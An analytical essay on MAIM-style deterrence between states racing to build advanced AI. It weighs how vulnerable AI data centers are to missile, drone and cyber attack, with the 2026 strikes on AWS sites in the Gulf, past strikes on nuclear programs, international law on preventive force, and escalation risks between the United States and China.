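A physical attack could delay an AI project longer than most hacking, because developers can restore files from a backup but have to wait for new chips and buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues think nobody can defend a large data center above ground against hypersonic missiles, or move one underground in time. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues object that there are hundreds of targets, too many for the United States or China to hit without nuclear weapons. Who is right depends largely on how many sites an attacker would have to hit.

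### How concentrated the chips are

Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers, most of them in the United States. Their computing equipment can draw 15.7 gigawatts, and the sites as a whole can draw 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. The largest site has about 1.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, and the five largest together have 28 percent of the 15.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that all 99 hold 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, though the share could be from 30 to 79 percent. The five largest would then hold roughly 13 percent of the world's total.

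AI computing power seems to be growing more concentrated. In November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, it took 13 large American sites to reach about 15 percent of the world's total. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Ownership is concentrated too, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owning 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

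Much less is known about China's data centers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the computing power of the largest American site. But Globaia's *The Build-out* points out that only 3 of the 86 sites Epoch AI tracked at the time were Chinese, which reflects the limits of public sources rather than what China has built. Chinese planners have fairly good public information about where American data centers are, while American planners have to rely on their intelligence services to find Chinese ones.

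Nearly all large AI data centers eventually connect to the public grid, even if they start with their own power plants. Most have diesel generators for emergencies, but at the largest sites these increasingly cover only part of the load. This dependence on the grid may not last, since Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) finds that the largest sites proposed in the first half of 2026 would generate all their own power. An attack on such a plant would not black out a city, which fits the advice of Hendrycks and colleagues to build in remote places.

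### How many sites an attacker would have to hit

A rough estimate for one company helps test the two claims. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, four times as many as a year earlier. If that number quadruples again in 2026, it will reach about 7 million. The world's five largest data centers together hold 4.9 million. An average site on Epoch AI's list holds perhaps 175,000, so a developer with 7 million would fill about 40 such sites. OpenAI used roughly half its computing power in 2025 for research and training, and the rest to serve customers.

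| What the attacker wants to disable | Sites it would have to hit |
|---|---|
| One large training run | One, or a few linked sites |
| A leading developer's research and training | About 20 of average size |
| Everything that developer runs | About 40 of average size |
| Nearly half the world's AI computing power | All 99 on Epoch AI's list |

These numbers support Mazarr's figure of "hundreds" for a whole country's AI industry, but not for a single project. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a single training run is exposed, but stopping one may not achieve much. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, so the company could have continued its experiments elsewhere.

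An intelligence recursion would be even harder to stop at one site. Thousands of AI systems researching separate problems do not need to be in the same building, and they could run on chips normally used to serve customers. A government could also give a damaged project chips from other companies, since the leading developers do not use most of the world's AI computing power. Stopping a recursion would probably require at least what the second row of the table describes.

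Whether 20 targets are too many to hit depends on how far away they are. Iran fired almost 1,000 missiles and drones at the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in about four days, but the UAE is just across the Gulf. Few conventional missiles can cross the Pacific, though bombers and submarines can carry shorter-range ones closer. Distance also gives less protection than it once did. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia by truck and damaged bombers thousands of miles from the front. Hitting 20 sites in America would still be much harder for China than hitting three in the Gulf was for Iran.

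### Data centers under fire in 2026

On March 1, 2026, at the start of the US and Israeli war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes caused structural damage and cut power, according to Amazon's statement in Fortune (2026), and water used to fight the fires did further damage. The Uptime Institute considers this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

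AWS divides each region into separate "availability zones" so that one can take over if another has a fire or a power cut. The drones knocked out two of the UAE's three zones at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the usual backup plans failed because they were designed for the loss of only one zone.

Iran later attacked the sites again. *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (Arab News, 2026) reported that, as of April 30, AWS expected repairs to take several more months. On September 15, more than six months after the first attack, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of the UAE zones. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that the Bahrain region was also effectively offline and that AWS was still replacing equipment.

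This delay is longer than most single acts of hacking would cause. But it reflects more than repair time, because Iran attacked repeatedly and AWS may have seen little point in rebuilding quickly in a war zone. Most customers had also moved to other regions by September, using backups or copies. An AI developer could save its model weights in the same way, but it would need somewhere to run them. A bank can rent a few servers in another country the same day, but a developer that loses 100,000 advanced chips may not find anyone with that many to spare.

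Iran also threatened an AI data center to protect its own infrastructure. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that on April 3 a general in Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened to destroy the Stargate campus, a site for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants. This was deterrence by punishment, and Iran stated no objection to the AI itself.

Microsoft reported in June 2022 that Russia had aimed a cruise missile at a Ukrainian government data center early in its invasion. The government kept working because it had moved its data to commercial data centers elsewhere in Europe, in countries Russia was afraid to attack because doing so would widen the war. Iran, by contrast, attacked Amazon's data centers in the Gulf states even though it was not at war with those states. Data centers in Ukraine may still have to run on generators even if they are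 undamaged, because Russia has since attacked the country's power grid many times.

### Burial and air defense

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data center takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. They expect a project large enough to support a bid for dominance to cost several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, and the owner could not easily add ten times as many chips later. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and a rival would have years to sabotage construction.

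Larry Hall, who sells space in American bunkers, gives lower figures. In *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026), he says that building underground costs about twice as much as building above ground and takes more than three years, rather than one and a half to three. Hall has a reason to make bunkers sound practical, and most of his customers want something smaller than a city block, so his figures are probably too low for a gigawatt site.

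Even so, money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to burying data centers. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of AI computing costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for construction, land and utilities. If building underground doubled the $12 billion, the total would rise by about a third.

The delay from digging matters more, because the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A company that opened its site 18 months late would face rivals whose sites had about three and a half times the power capacity. After a four-year delay, they would have 28 times the capacity, if the trend lasted that long. Burying data centers is therefore a poor strategy for winning a race, though it may suit a country that mainly wants to protect what it already has.

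The UAE had planned a single 5-gigawatt AI data center campus of ten square miles, but six people told Reuters that the government was revising the design (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The campus will probably become a network of sites across the country. Some may be underground, and those with the most sensitive data may be inside mountains. The new design also includes interceptors for drones and missiles, jamming equipment and probably blast-resistant concrete. Reuters could not find out how much this would add to the cost or the building time. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was going ahead as planned.

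The war also provides some evidence about interceptors. By March 3 the Emirati defense ministry had counted 186 ballistic missiles and 812 drones, according to Briefly's *UAE considers striking Iranian missile sites as regional war spreads*, a summary of an Axios report. Air defenses stopped 172 of the missiles, 13 fell into the sea, and one landed on Emirati territory. Air defenses also stopped 755 of the drones, or 93 percent, and the other 57 hit the country.

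That is a good record for defending a country but not good enough for protecting a particular building. If each drone has a 7 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who sends ten at one data center has about an even chance of at least one hit, and one who sends 30 has an 89 percent chance. Hypersonic missiles, which Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind, should be harder to stop than drones. But interceptors still help Mazarr's argument, because an attacker who needs 30 weapons for each target runs out sooner.

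### Spreading a project out

The computer scientist Murat Kantarcioglu told Jones that copying data to distant regions is the cheapest protection. Spreading out the chips is harder, because they must constantly exchange results during a large training run.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes. Sending a full set of updates over a link that carries a trillion bits per second takes 16 seconds. If each training step takes ten seconds, two distant sites that exchange updates after every step will spend most of their time waiting. In 2023, Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that reduces this waiting. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, then the sites combine their changes and start again from the result. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites in the example would spend 16 seconds communicating for every 83 minutes of training.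 In the company's experiments, eight groups of chips communicated 500 times less than usual and produced a model about as good.

Companies already train large models at more than one site. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its best model of 2023, across several data centers, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked sites in Wisconsin and Georgia to work on the same training runs. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* calls training across several campuses a growing focus for the industry. These companies link a small number of sites with fast private connections. Training over the ordinary internet was still much smaller in scale in late 2024, when the startup Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The training run took about 6 × 10²² operations, and DeepSeek-R1 took more than 60 times as many.

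If a developer can spread a training run evenly over ten sites, an attacker who destroys two of them slows it by only about a fifth. Spreading the run requires extra network equipment and a more complicated system. It also gives the developer more staff, suppliers and connections to protect, which may make the project easier to spy on.

Most companies still prefer very large sites because one big campus is simpler to run. But they have to find electricity wherever they can, which pushes them to build in more places. Some dispersal will therefore happen for commercial reasons, even if nobody fears a missile attack.

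### Secret sites

An owner can also try to hide a data center, but satellites would easily spot the largest. In the United States, companies usually need an air quality permit for their backup generators, and the applications are often public. The location of the Stargate campus had not been public when Iran's armed forces showed it on a map, which two people confirmed to Reuters was correct.

Smaller data centers are easier to miss, and Epoch AI says the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant share of the world's AI computing power. It has also had trouble with a standard AWS design that can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. It expects designs like this to become less practical as chips use more power.

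A hidden site of 100 megawatts might hold the equivalent of 110,000 H100s, about 7 percent of the largest known site's total. Its owner would need more than a dozen such sites to match the largest one, and each would add to the risk of discovery by an informer or a satellite. Hiding is therefore a poor way to seek dominance while rivals build in the open. Hidden sites are a much bigger problem for an early halt, because a single site of this size could exceed the 10²⁴ operations allowed in MIRI's draft agreement in about six hours.

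### What hardening tells a rival

Hendrycks and colleagues call hardening huge data centers "extraordinarily prohibitive and unwise", but they still want a pact against it because a rival may see hardening as the start of a bid for dominance. Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller see such hardening as a source of stability.

A fortified data center should be less alarming if many innocent owners would also build one. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival is making a bid for dominance, and that anyone making such a bid would certainly fortify their data centers. If one in ten innocent owners would do the same, learning that the rival has fortified its data centers should raise the government's estimate to 53 percent. If eight in ten would, the estimate should rise only to 12 percent.

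The Iran war has probably moved the world toward the second case. Data center owners in the Gulf now have an obvious reason to want concrete and interceptors, so the UAE's new design can be explained without assuming that the country seeks world domination. Hendrycks and colleagues' argument was stronger in March 2025, when no military had attacked a big cloud company's data centers. It still has some force in the United States and China, where drone attacks from a neighbor are not a serious worry. A gigawatt site deep under a mountain there would be hard to explain as protection against terrorists.

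Interceptors that stop cheap drones would not stop a great power's best missiles, so they leave data centers with most of the vulnerability that MAIM relies on. Deep burial is more alarming because it could protect against those missiles, but it takes years and is visible from the start. A rival would have time to ask questions before it had to choose between attacking and accepting the result. This makes burial less likely to cause a sudden crisis than Hendrycks and colleagues fear, unless AI progress becomes so fast that a few years of construction is too long to wait.

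Spreading a project across several sites is the hardest case for MAIM, because it protects the project at least as well as fortifying a single site does and looks like ordinary business. China could object to an American data center inside a mountain, but it could hardly treat building in both Ohio and Texas as a step toward war. A pact against fortification would not cover this, so a leading country could become much harder to disable without breaking any promise or meaning to threaten anyone.

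## Past strikes and sabotage against weapons programs, and the law

Governments have attacked one another's weapons programs before, almost always nuclear ones, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran. These attacks are the best available evidence of how a government reacts when another government wrecks its most valued project, and of what other countries will accept as self-defense.

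### Osirak and al-Kibar

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s took less than two minutes to destroy Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was not yet running. The strike killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Israel had tried sabotage first. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) reports that in April 1979 Israeli agents set off explosions at a plant near Toulouse, damaging two reactor cores meant for Iraq.

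Estimates of the delay range from nothing to 15 years, the upper figure that former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak gave in 2002. Reiter's estimate is near the bottom because he thinks the reactor was a poor route to a bomb. Even an advanced design needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. The CIA estimated that Osirak could make roughly 1 kilogram a year, and Israel estimated 8 kilograms, so each bomb would have taken Iraq between eight months and five years. Iraqi workers would also have had to move uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times in front of French technicians, whose government supplied the fuel and could have cut it off.

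The raid seems to have made Saddam Hussein more determined. He brought back his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had been in prison since 1979, and told him to build a bomb in secret. Reiter reports that the program grew from 400 scientists to 7,000, and its cost from $400 million to $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was in ruins, while the KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and scatter their new facilities. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, and Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. The 1991 Gulf War ended the effort.

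In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes from newer Iraqi sources that Iraq had no real weapons program before Israel's 1981 raid, and that the raid started one. Reiter reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon, but the story comes from Khidhir Hamza, a defector whose honesty other insiders dispute. In Israel's favor, Braut-Hegghammer also finds that Iraq had to switch to a slower and harder technical route, so the raid probably did close off the easier one. But inspectors could watch Iraq's main nuclear work before the raid and could not afterward. A government that destroys a rival's best-known data center likewise risks pushing the rival's work out of sight.

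Israel's second raid, on September 6, 2007, went better. It destroyed a reactor at al-Kibar that Syria was building with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it, but Bush refused because he expected "severe blowback". Israel then said nothing in public for more than ten years. *The Al-Kibar Strike* (Chachko, 2018) explains that this silence was meant to let President Assad deny having a reactor, so that he would not feel obliged to retaliate. Assad did deny it, Syria bulldozed the site, and nobody has found evidence that it tried again.

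The strike on Syria is about as good a precedent as supporters of MAIM could want, but Syria had put its whole program in one building, depended on a foreign builder, and could not complain without admitting that it had broken its treaty obligations. An American company that lost a gigawatt data center would not deny that the data center had existed.

### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet worm took over the controllers that set the speed of Iran's centrifuges at Natanz, changed the speed until some centrifuges failed, and showed the operators recordings of normal readings. Experts discovered it in 2010. *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (Lindsay, 2013) calls it the first network attack known to have caused physical damage across a border.

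Most experts hold the United States and Israel responsible for Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, but neither country has ever acknowledged it. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and went on enriching uranium. Estimates of the delay run from almost nothing to about two years. Iran did not retaliate openly, though it built up its own hacking forces. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians with attacking US banks between 2011 and 2013, but nobody has shown that those attacks were revenge for Stuxnet.

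Lindsay thinks Stuxnet suggests that cyberweapons slightly favor strong states, because attacking industrial machinery takes so much skill and preparation. Many people had expected them to help weak states against strong ones. He also concludes that cyberattacks appeal most to governments when deterrence is working, since governments that fear open war look for something quieter. This supports part of the case for MAIM. The United States and China fear war with each other, so they would probably try sabotage before missiles. But Lindsay's argument gives no reason to think the sabotage would stop a project, and it suggests that a country as far behind as Russia would have little hope of carrying it out.

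### Iran since 2025

On June 13, 2025, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites, and on June 22 American bombers joined in. The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists.

President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program. Fortune (2025) reported that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency initially estimated a setback of only a few months. American agencies later reached an assessment between the two. They estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb, up from three to six months before the strikes, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

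That adds about six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* warns against confusing this with the time needed to rebuild the whole program. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate in March 2026 that there was no evidence Iran had tried to rebuild the bombed facilities before the next war began, according to Newswav's *US intelligence memo says Trump's extended Iran war has done little*. If she was right, the strikes had delayed the program by more than six months, because Iran had not started rebuilding. A country in a close AI race would probably start rebuilding immediately.

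The attackers also lost track of what they had not destroyed. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) planned to visit it on June 13, the day the bombing started. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was. It also could not account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) adds that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at an undamaged power plant. Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military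 threats* (2026).

The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026. Iran fired missiles and drones at targets in neighboring Gulf countries, including data centers, and choked traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* reports that the disruption in the strait blocked about a fifth of the world's oil supplies. Two months later, American estimates of how long Iran would need to build a bomb had not changed. *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026) attributes this to the attackers' focus on Iran's conventional forces. A country with no nuclear weapons, and a far weaker military than its attackers, still did serious damage to the world economy.

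### The decision not to attack China

The closest case to a US-China contest over AI dates from the early 1960s, when China was about to become the fifth nuclear power. President Kennedy seriously considered stopping it by force, but the United States never attacked. The options Fuhrmann lists included sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland and using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese facilities. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, ask whether the Soviet Union might help restrain China, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was not interested.

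In 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a Chinese bomb would change little, because American forces would remain far stronger, and that an attack would at best buy time. On September 15 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would prefer a Chinese test to an unprovoked American attack. China tested a bomb on October 16. American analysts had expected a later test using plutonium, but the bomb used enriched uranium from a different plant, so bombing the reactor they were worried about would not have prevented the test.

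Critics of MAIM can point out that the United States seriously considered attacking China's nuclear program but held back, even though China was poorer and did not yet have nuclear weapons. But the planner's main argument was that America could tolerate a Chinese bomb, and that argument would not reassure a government that expected a rival's superintelligence to disarm it.

China already had nuclear weapons in 1969, when the Soviet Union considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites during fighting on their border. Soviet hints of an attack probably helped push China into border talks that October, but China kept its weapons.

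### How often strikes happen, and against whom

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's program, while wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. The sample is small and the cases range from commandos in occupied Norway to cruise missiles in Iraq, so the study is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting how many months an attack will delay a program.

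Peacetime bombing of nuclear facilities is rare. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) reviewed the record since 1941 and found only two cases, both Israeli raids. Quieter methods are more common. In *Replication Data for*, a study of preventive attacks from 1942 to 2023, Horschig reports that such attacks have become more frequent and that assassination is the most common method. Hendrycks and colleagues do not include killing researchers in their escalation ladder, but a government following past practice might add it.

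*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, a statistical study by Fuhrmann and Kreps, finds that states are more likely to attack, or consider attacking, a nuclear program if they have fought its owner before, if the owner is highly autocratic, and if the two states' foreign policies diverge. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran unlikely, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries exchanged direct fire in 2024, and Israel attacked the following year, which fits the study's finding about past conflict better than it fits the 2012 forecast. An American attack on China would fit the study's findings better than a Chinese attack on America. The two countries fought each other in Korea, and Fuhrmann notes that every non-nuclear state whose facilities were attacked was undemocratic.

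An earlier version of the study seems to favor MAIM. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither fear of retaliation nor fear of condemnation deters states from attacking nuclear programs, because states that feel threatened enough will accept severe consequences. But the study covers targets that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Fuhrmann's survey also includes exceptions. Officials in Washington thought the consequences of attacking China or North Korea would be too severe, and India dropped a plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant partly because it feared condemnation. The survey's only attack on a nuclear-armed state's facilities came in 1991, when Iraq, already under heavy bombing, fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona plant and missed.

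The United States and China would also be harder to set back, because both have already mastered AI technology. Braut-Hegghammer argues in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011) that a country early in its nuclear program may give up after an attack, while one that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster and has more reason to.

AI developers, at least those in China, depend on foreign suppliers as Iraq's nuclear program did. France never rebuilt the Osirak reactor, and Chinese developers still want foreign chips. MIRI asks why there have been no visible threats or sabotage against AI projects so far, beyond export controls. One reason may be that these controls slow China down without the risks of an attack.

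### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful, though it declined to rule on nuclear deterrence as a policy. A deterrence regime built on threats of force therefore has a legal problem even if no state attacks. If bombing a rival's data center to stop a training run would violate the Charter, so would a clear public threat to do it.

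The UN Charter's ban on the use of force has two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto that. Article 51 also preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs".

Many lawyers accept that a state may use force in self-defense before an attack hits it. They usually start with the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada in 1837. British forces crossed the Niagara River, set the boat on fire and sent it toward the falls. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Its actions also had to be proportionate to that need.

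Israel could not meet this test at Osirak, because the attack it feared was years away, if it was coming at all. According to Chachko, Israel argued instead that the reactor was about to start up, and that bombing it after that would spread radioactive fallout over civilians. Israel was treating the threat as imminent because its own last chance to act was near. A government that attacked an AI project before an intelligence recursion would have to do the same.

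The UN Security Council rejected the argument. *Resolution 487 (1981)*, adopted 15 to 0 with the United States in favor, condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter and found Iraq entitled to redress, but imposed no sanctions. Israel's position has since won some support. The United States and Britain now say that whether a state will have another chance to act is relevant to imminence, but they still mean an attack that somebody is planning. Chachko reports that most international lawyers hold the stricter view.

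*Attacking the Atom* indicates that the strikes that delayed nuclear programs came well before any threat was imminent, which is when the law supports them least. For AI, this means the red lines with the most warning time, such as those around chip factories, are the hardest to defend in court.

### Whether the rules are changing

Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the hope that norms will adapt, which has some basis in law because customary law can change through what states do and what they claim the law allows. Chachko thinks the silence that followed the Syrian raid might suggest growing tolerance of such strikes in extreme cases. *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence* (Opinio Juris, 2018) replies that Israel had offered no legal justification, so other states had nothing to accept or reject. Chachko answers that silence can sometimes count anyway. The Opinio Juris argument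 seems stronger, especially since the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 states, condemned the raid in 2012. If it is right, covert sabotage of AI projects would not help make such sabotage lawful, however often states got away with it.

The 2025 attack on Iran matters more as a precedent, because the United States openly told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defense. NATO's secretary general said the American strikes were lawful, while China and the BRICS group, to which both China and Iran belong, condemned them as a serious violation of the UN Charter. American and Israeli officials called the 2026 war preemptive too, but Gabbard's testimony makes that harder to accept. MAIM depends above all on an understanding between Washington and Beijing, which have taken opposite sides on preventive force.

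### Cyber operations, countermeasures and necessity

No treaty defines when a cyber operation counts as force. Most governments that have taken a position compare its scale and effects with those of ordinary weapons. The Tallinn Manual, a 2013 study of how existing law applies to cyber operations, classifies Stuxnet as a use of force because it broke machines. The manual reports disagreement on whether Stuxnet was also an armed attack, which would have given Iran a right to use force in self-defense. The manual's approach gives roughly the following results for AI projects in peacetime.

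| Act against an AI project | Likely legal status |
|---|---|
| Reading messages or copying weights | Spying, which international law does not ban in general |
| Corrupting training data or weights | Probably not force, but perhaps unlawful interference |
| Overheating chips until they fail | Probably force |
| Shutting down a power plant, with deaths in the area it serves | Force, and perhaps an armed attack |
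| Bombing a data center | Force, and almost certainly an armed attack |

The International Court of Justice has held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. The United States disagrees, and claims a right of self-defense against any unlawful use of force. By that standard, a Chinese worm that burned out chips in Virginia could justify an American military response, and China could claim the same right if an American worm burned out its chips.

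Milder sabotage might be lawful as a countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law. A countermeasure must not involve force, must be proportionate, and should be reversible where possible. Slowing down a training run might qualify, but burning out the chips would not. The larger obstacle is that the other state must already have broken the law. No general rule forbids building superintelligence, so building it would not by itself justify a countermeasure.

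A state can plead necessity to excuse an unlawful act that was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril, even if the target did nothing wrong. In a 1997 case about Hungary's decision to abandon a dam project on the Danube, the International Court of Justice said that even a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain enough, but that fear of a possible peril is not enough. Yudkowsky might say that the peril from superintelligence is certain enough, but most governments could not, since they have no agreed way to estimate the risk. The plea can't excuse aggression, and it also fails if the act seriously harms another state's essential interests or if the state making the plea helped create the danger, which would probably rule out a government that was racing to build superintelligence itself.

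### Data centers as targets in war

Once a war has begun, a different body of law decides what each side may attack. A building is a lawful target, whoever owns it, if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A commercial data center is therefore a lawful target if it runs an army's targeting software, but not if it only serves an ordinary chatbot.

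A site training a model that the army hopes to use later might be a lawful target, because the rule covers intended future use, but an attacker needs more than a guess that the model will one day matter. The United States defines lawful targets more broadly than most countries and would include some industries that only sustain a war effort. Even an attack on a lawful target must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the advantage the attacker expects, and cloud data centers often serve hospitals and banks as well as armies. The researchers are civilians, so an enemy may target them only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and designing a model would rarely count.

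Disabling the power plant instead, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, may be legally worse if the plant is nuclear. Fuhrmann points to Article 56 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which protects nuclear power stations with only narrow exceptions. China has joined the protocol, but the United States has not. In 2024 Amazon bought a data center campus beside a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

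### Whether seeking AI dominance is an act of war

Hendrycks and Khoja write that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", and that sabotage can be a proportionate response. This is wrong under present law. "Act of war" has had little legal force since 1945, and a state's right to defend itself depends on an armed attack, which a training run is not. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that states may arm themselves as heavily as they like unless they have agreed to a limit. It is hard to see why this rule would cover missiles but not AI.

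The claim gets stronger if the owner states its plans. A government that announced it would use superintelligence to force its rivals to submit might be making an unlawful threat, and the rivals could respond with countermeasures. If they had good evidence that the government would launch a disarming strike as soon as the system was ready, they would have a serious argument for self-defense. That argument would rest on the planned strike, so it would apply equally if the weapon were an ordinary missile.

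States may have a better legal argument if they fear losing control of AI than if they fear domination. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights, and a related duty covers serious environmental harm across borders. A government that let a company run an intelligence recursion without precautions might be breaking such a duty. Other states could then respond with measures short of force, which would include some of the milder sabotage on the escalation ladder. No court has applied these rules to AI.

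A treaty would settle more legal questions than waiting for norms to change. If the United States and China had agreed to a limit like the one in MIRI's draft and either exceeded it, that would be a breach, and the other could lawfully respond with countermeasures. The treaty would not make it lawful to bomb a country that had not joined.

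## Credibility, escalation and the incentive to strike first

A government that thinks its survival is at stake may be willing to break international law, but it still has to consider how a nuclear-armed rival would respond. If it is too afraid of that response to attack, its threats won't deter anyone, but if it isn't afraid enough, it may start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

### Fear of retaliation

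Delaney thinks fear of escalation might stop China from attacking American AI projects even if Beijing expected to lose its place as a great power. He points out that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major wars with each other. He adds that Washington might take an attack more seriously than Beijing intended, because AI data centers also support the American economy and armed forces.

Conventional strikes between nuclear powers don't always lead to nuclear war. In May 2025, India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and drones, then agreed to a ceasefire after four days. But neither country had destroyed something its rival saw as the key to its future, so both could stop without giving up much.

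The United States has deliberately left unclear how it would respond to a serious non-nuclear attack. Its 2010 and 2018 nuclear posture reviews both limit the use of nuclear weapons to "extreme circumstances". NTI notes that the 2018 review added that these could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", such as attacks on American or allied civilians, infrastructure or nuclear forces. Air & Space Forces Magazine took this to mean a debilitating cyberattack or one that badly damaged the power grid. NTI calls the change unprecedented, but officials at a briefing published by the Department of Defense (now the Department of War) said it only clarified long-standing policy. The 2022 review changed the wording again but still allowed for a nuclear response to a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks.

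A missile strike on a data center in Virginia or a blackout across several states would fit the 2018 description, but a ruined training run probably would not. China would have little reason to believe that a U.S. president would risk nuclear war over a ruined run. It is hard to threaten retaliation for attacks whose source may never be identified, as the introduction to the volume by Kreps and colleagues also notes. American nuclear weapons therefore discourage the most violent maiming attacks much more than they discourage covert sabotage.

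China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, which would formally rule out a nuclear response to a conventional strike on its data centers. American planners can't be sure that it would keep this promise, and China could also do a lot of damage without nuclear weapons.

Chinese commentators have begun to discuss how China should respond. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), an August report by Jacob Stokes for CNAS, a Washington think tank, recommends that officials rehearse when and how they would intervene to block a Chinese AGI project. Stokes said at an online event on September 4 that American agencies should work out what intelligence they would need before taking extreme measures such as strikes on Chinese data centers, according to *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 蕃新聞. William Hartung, an arms analyst, called it reckless to risk war between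 two nuclear powers over a data center that might be used for AGI.

Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper Global Times, replied the next day. He wrote that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific, and against targets in the United States. He said he wanted to prevent a war by convincing Americans that attacking would bring them too much harm. Hu doesn't speak for the Chinese government, so his article is weak evidence of its plans. But an American president would have to take the possibility of retaliation seriously, and that may be enough to deter a strike.

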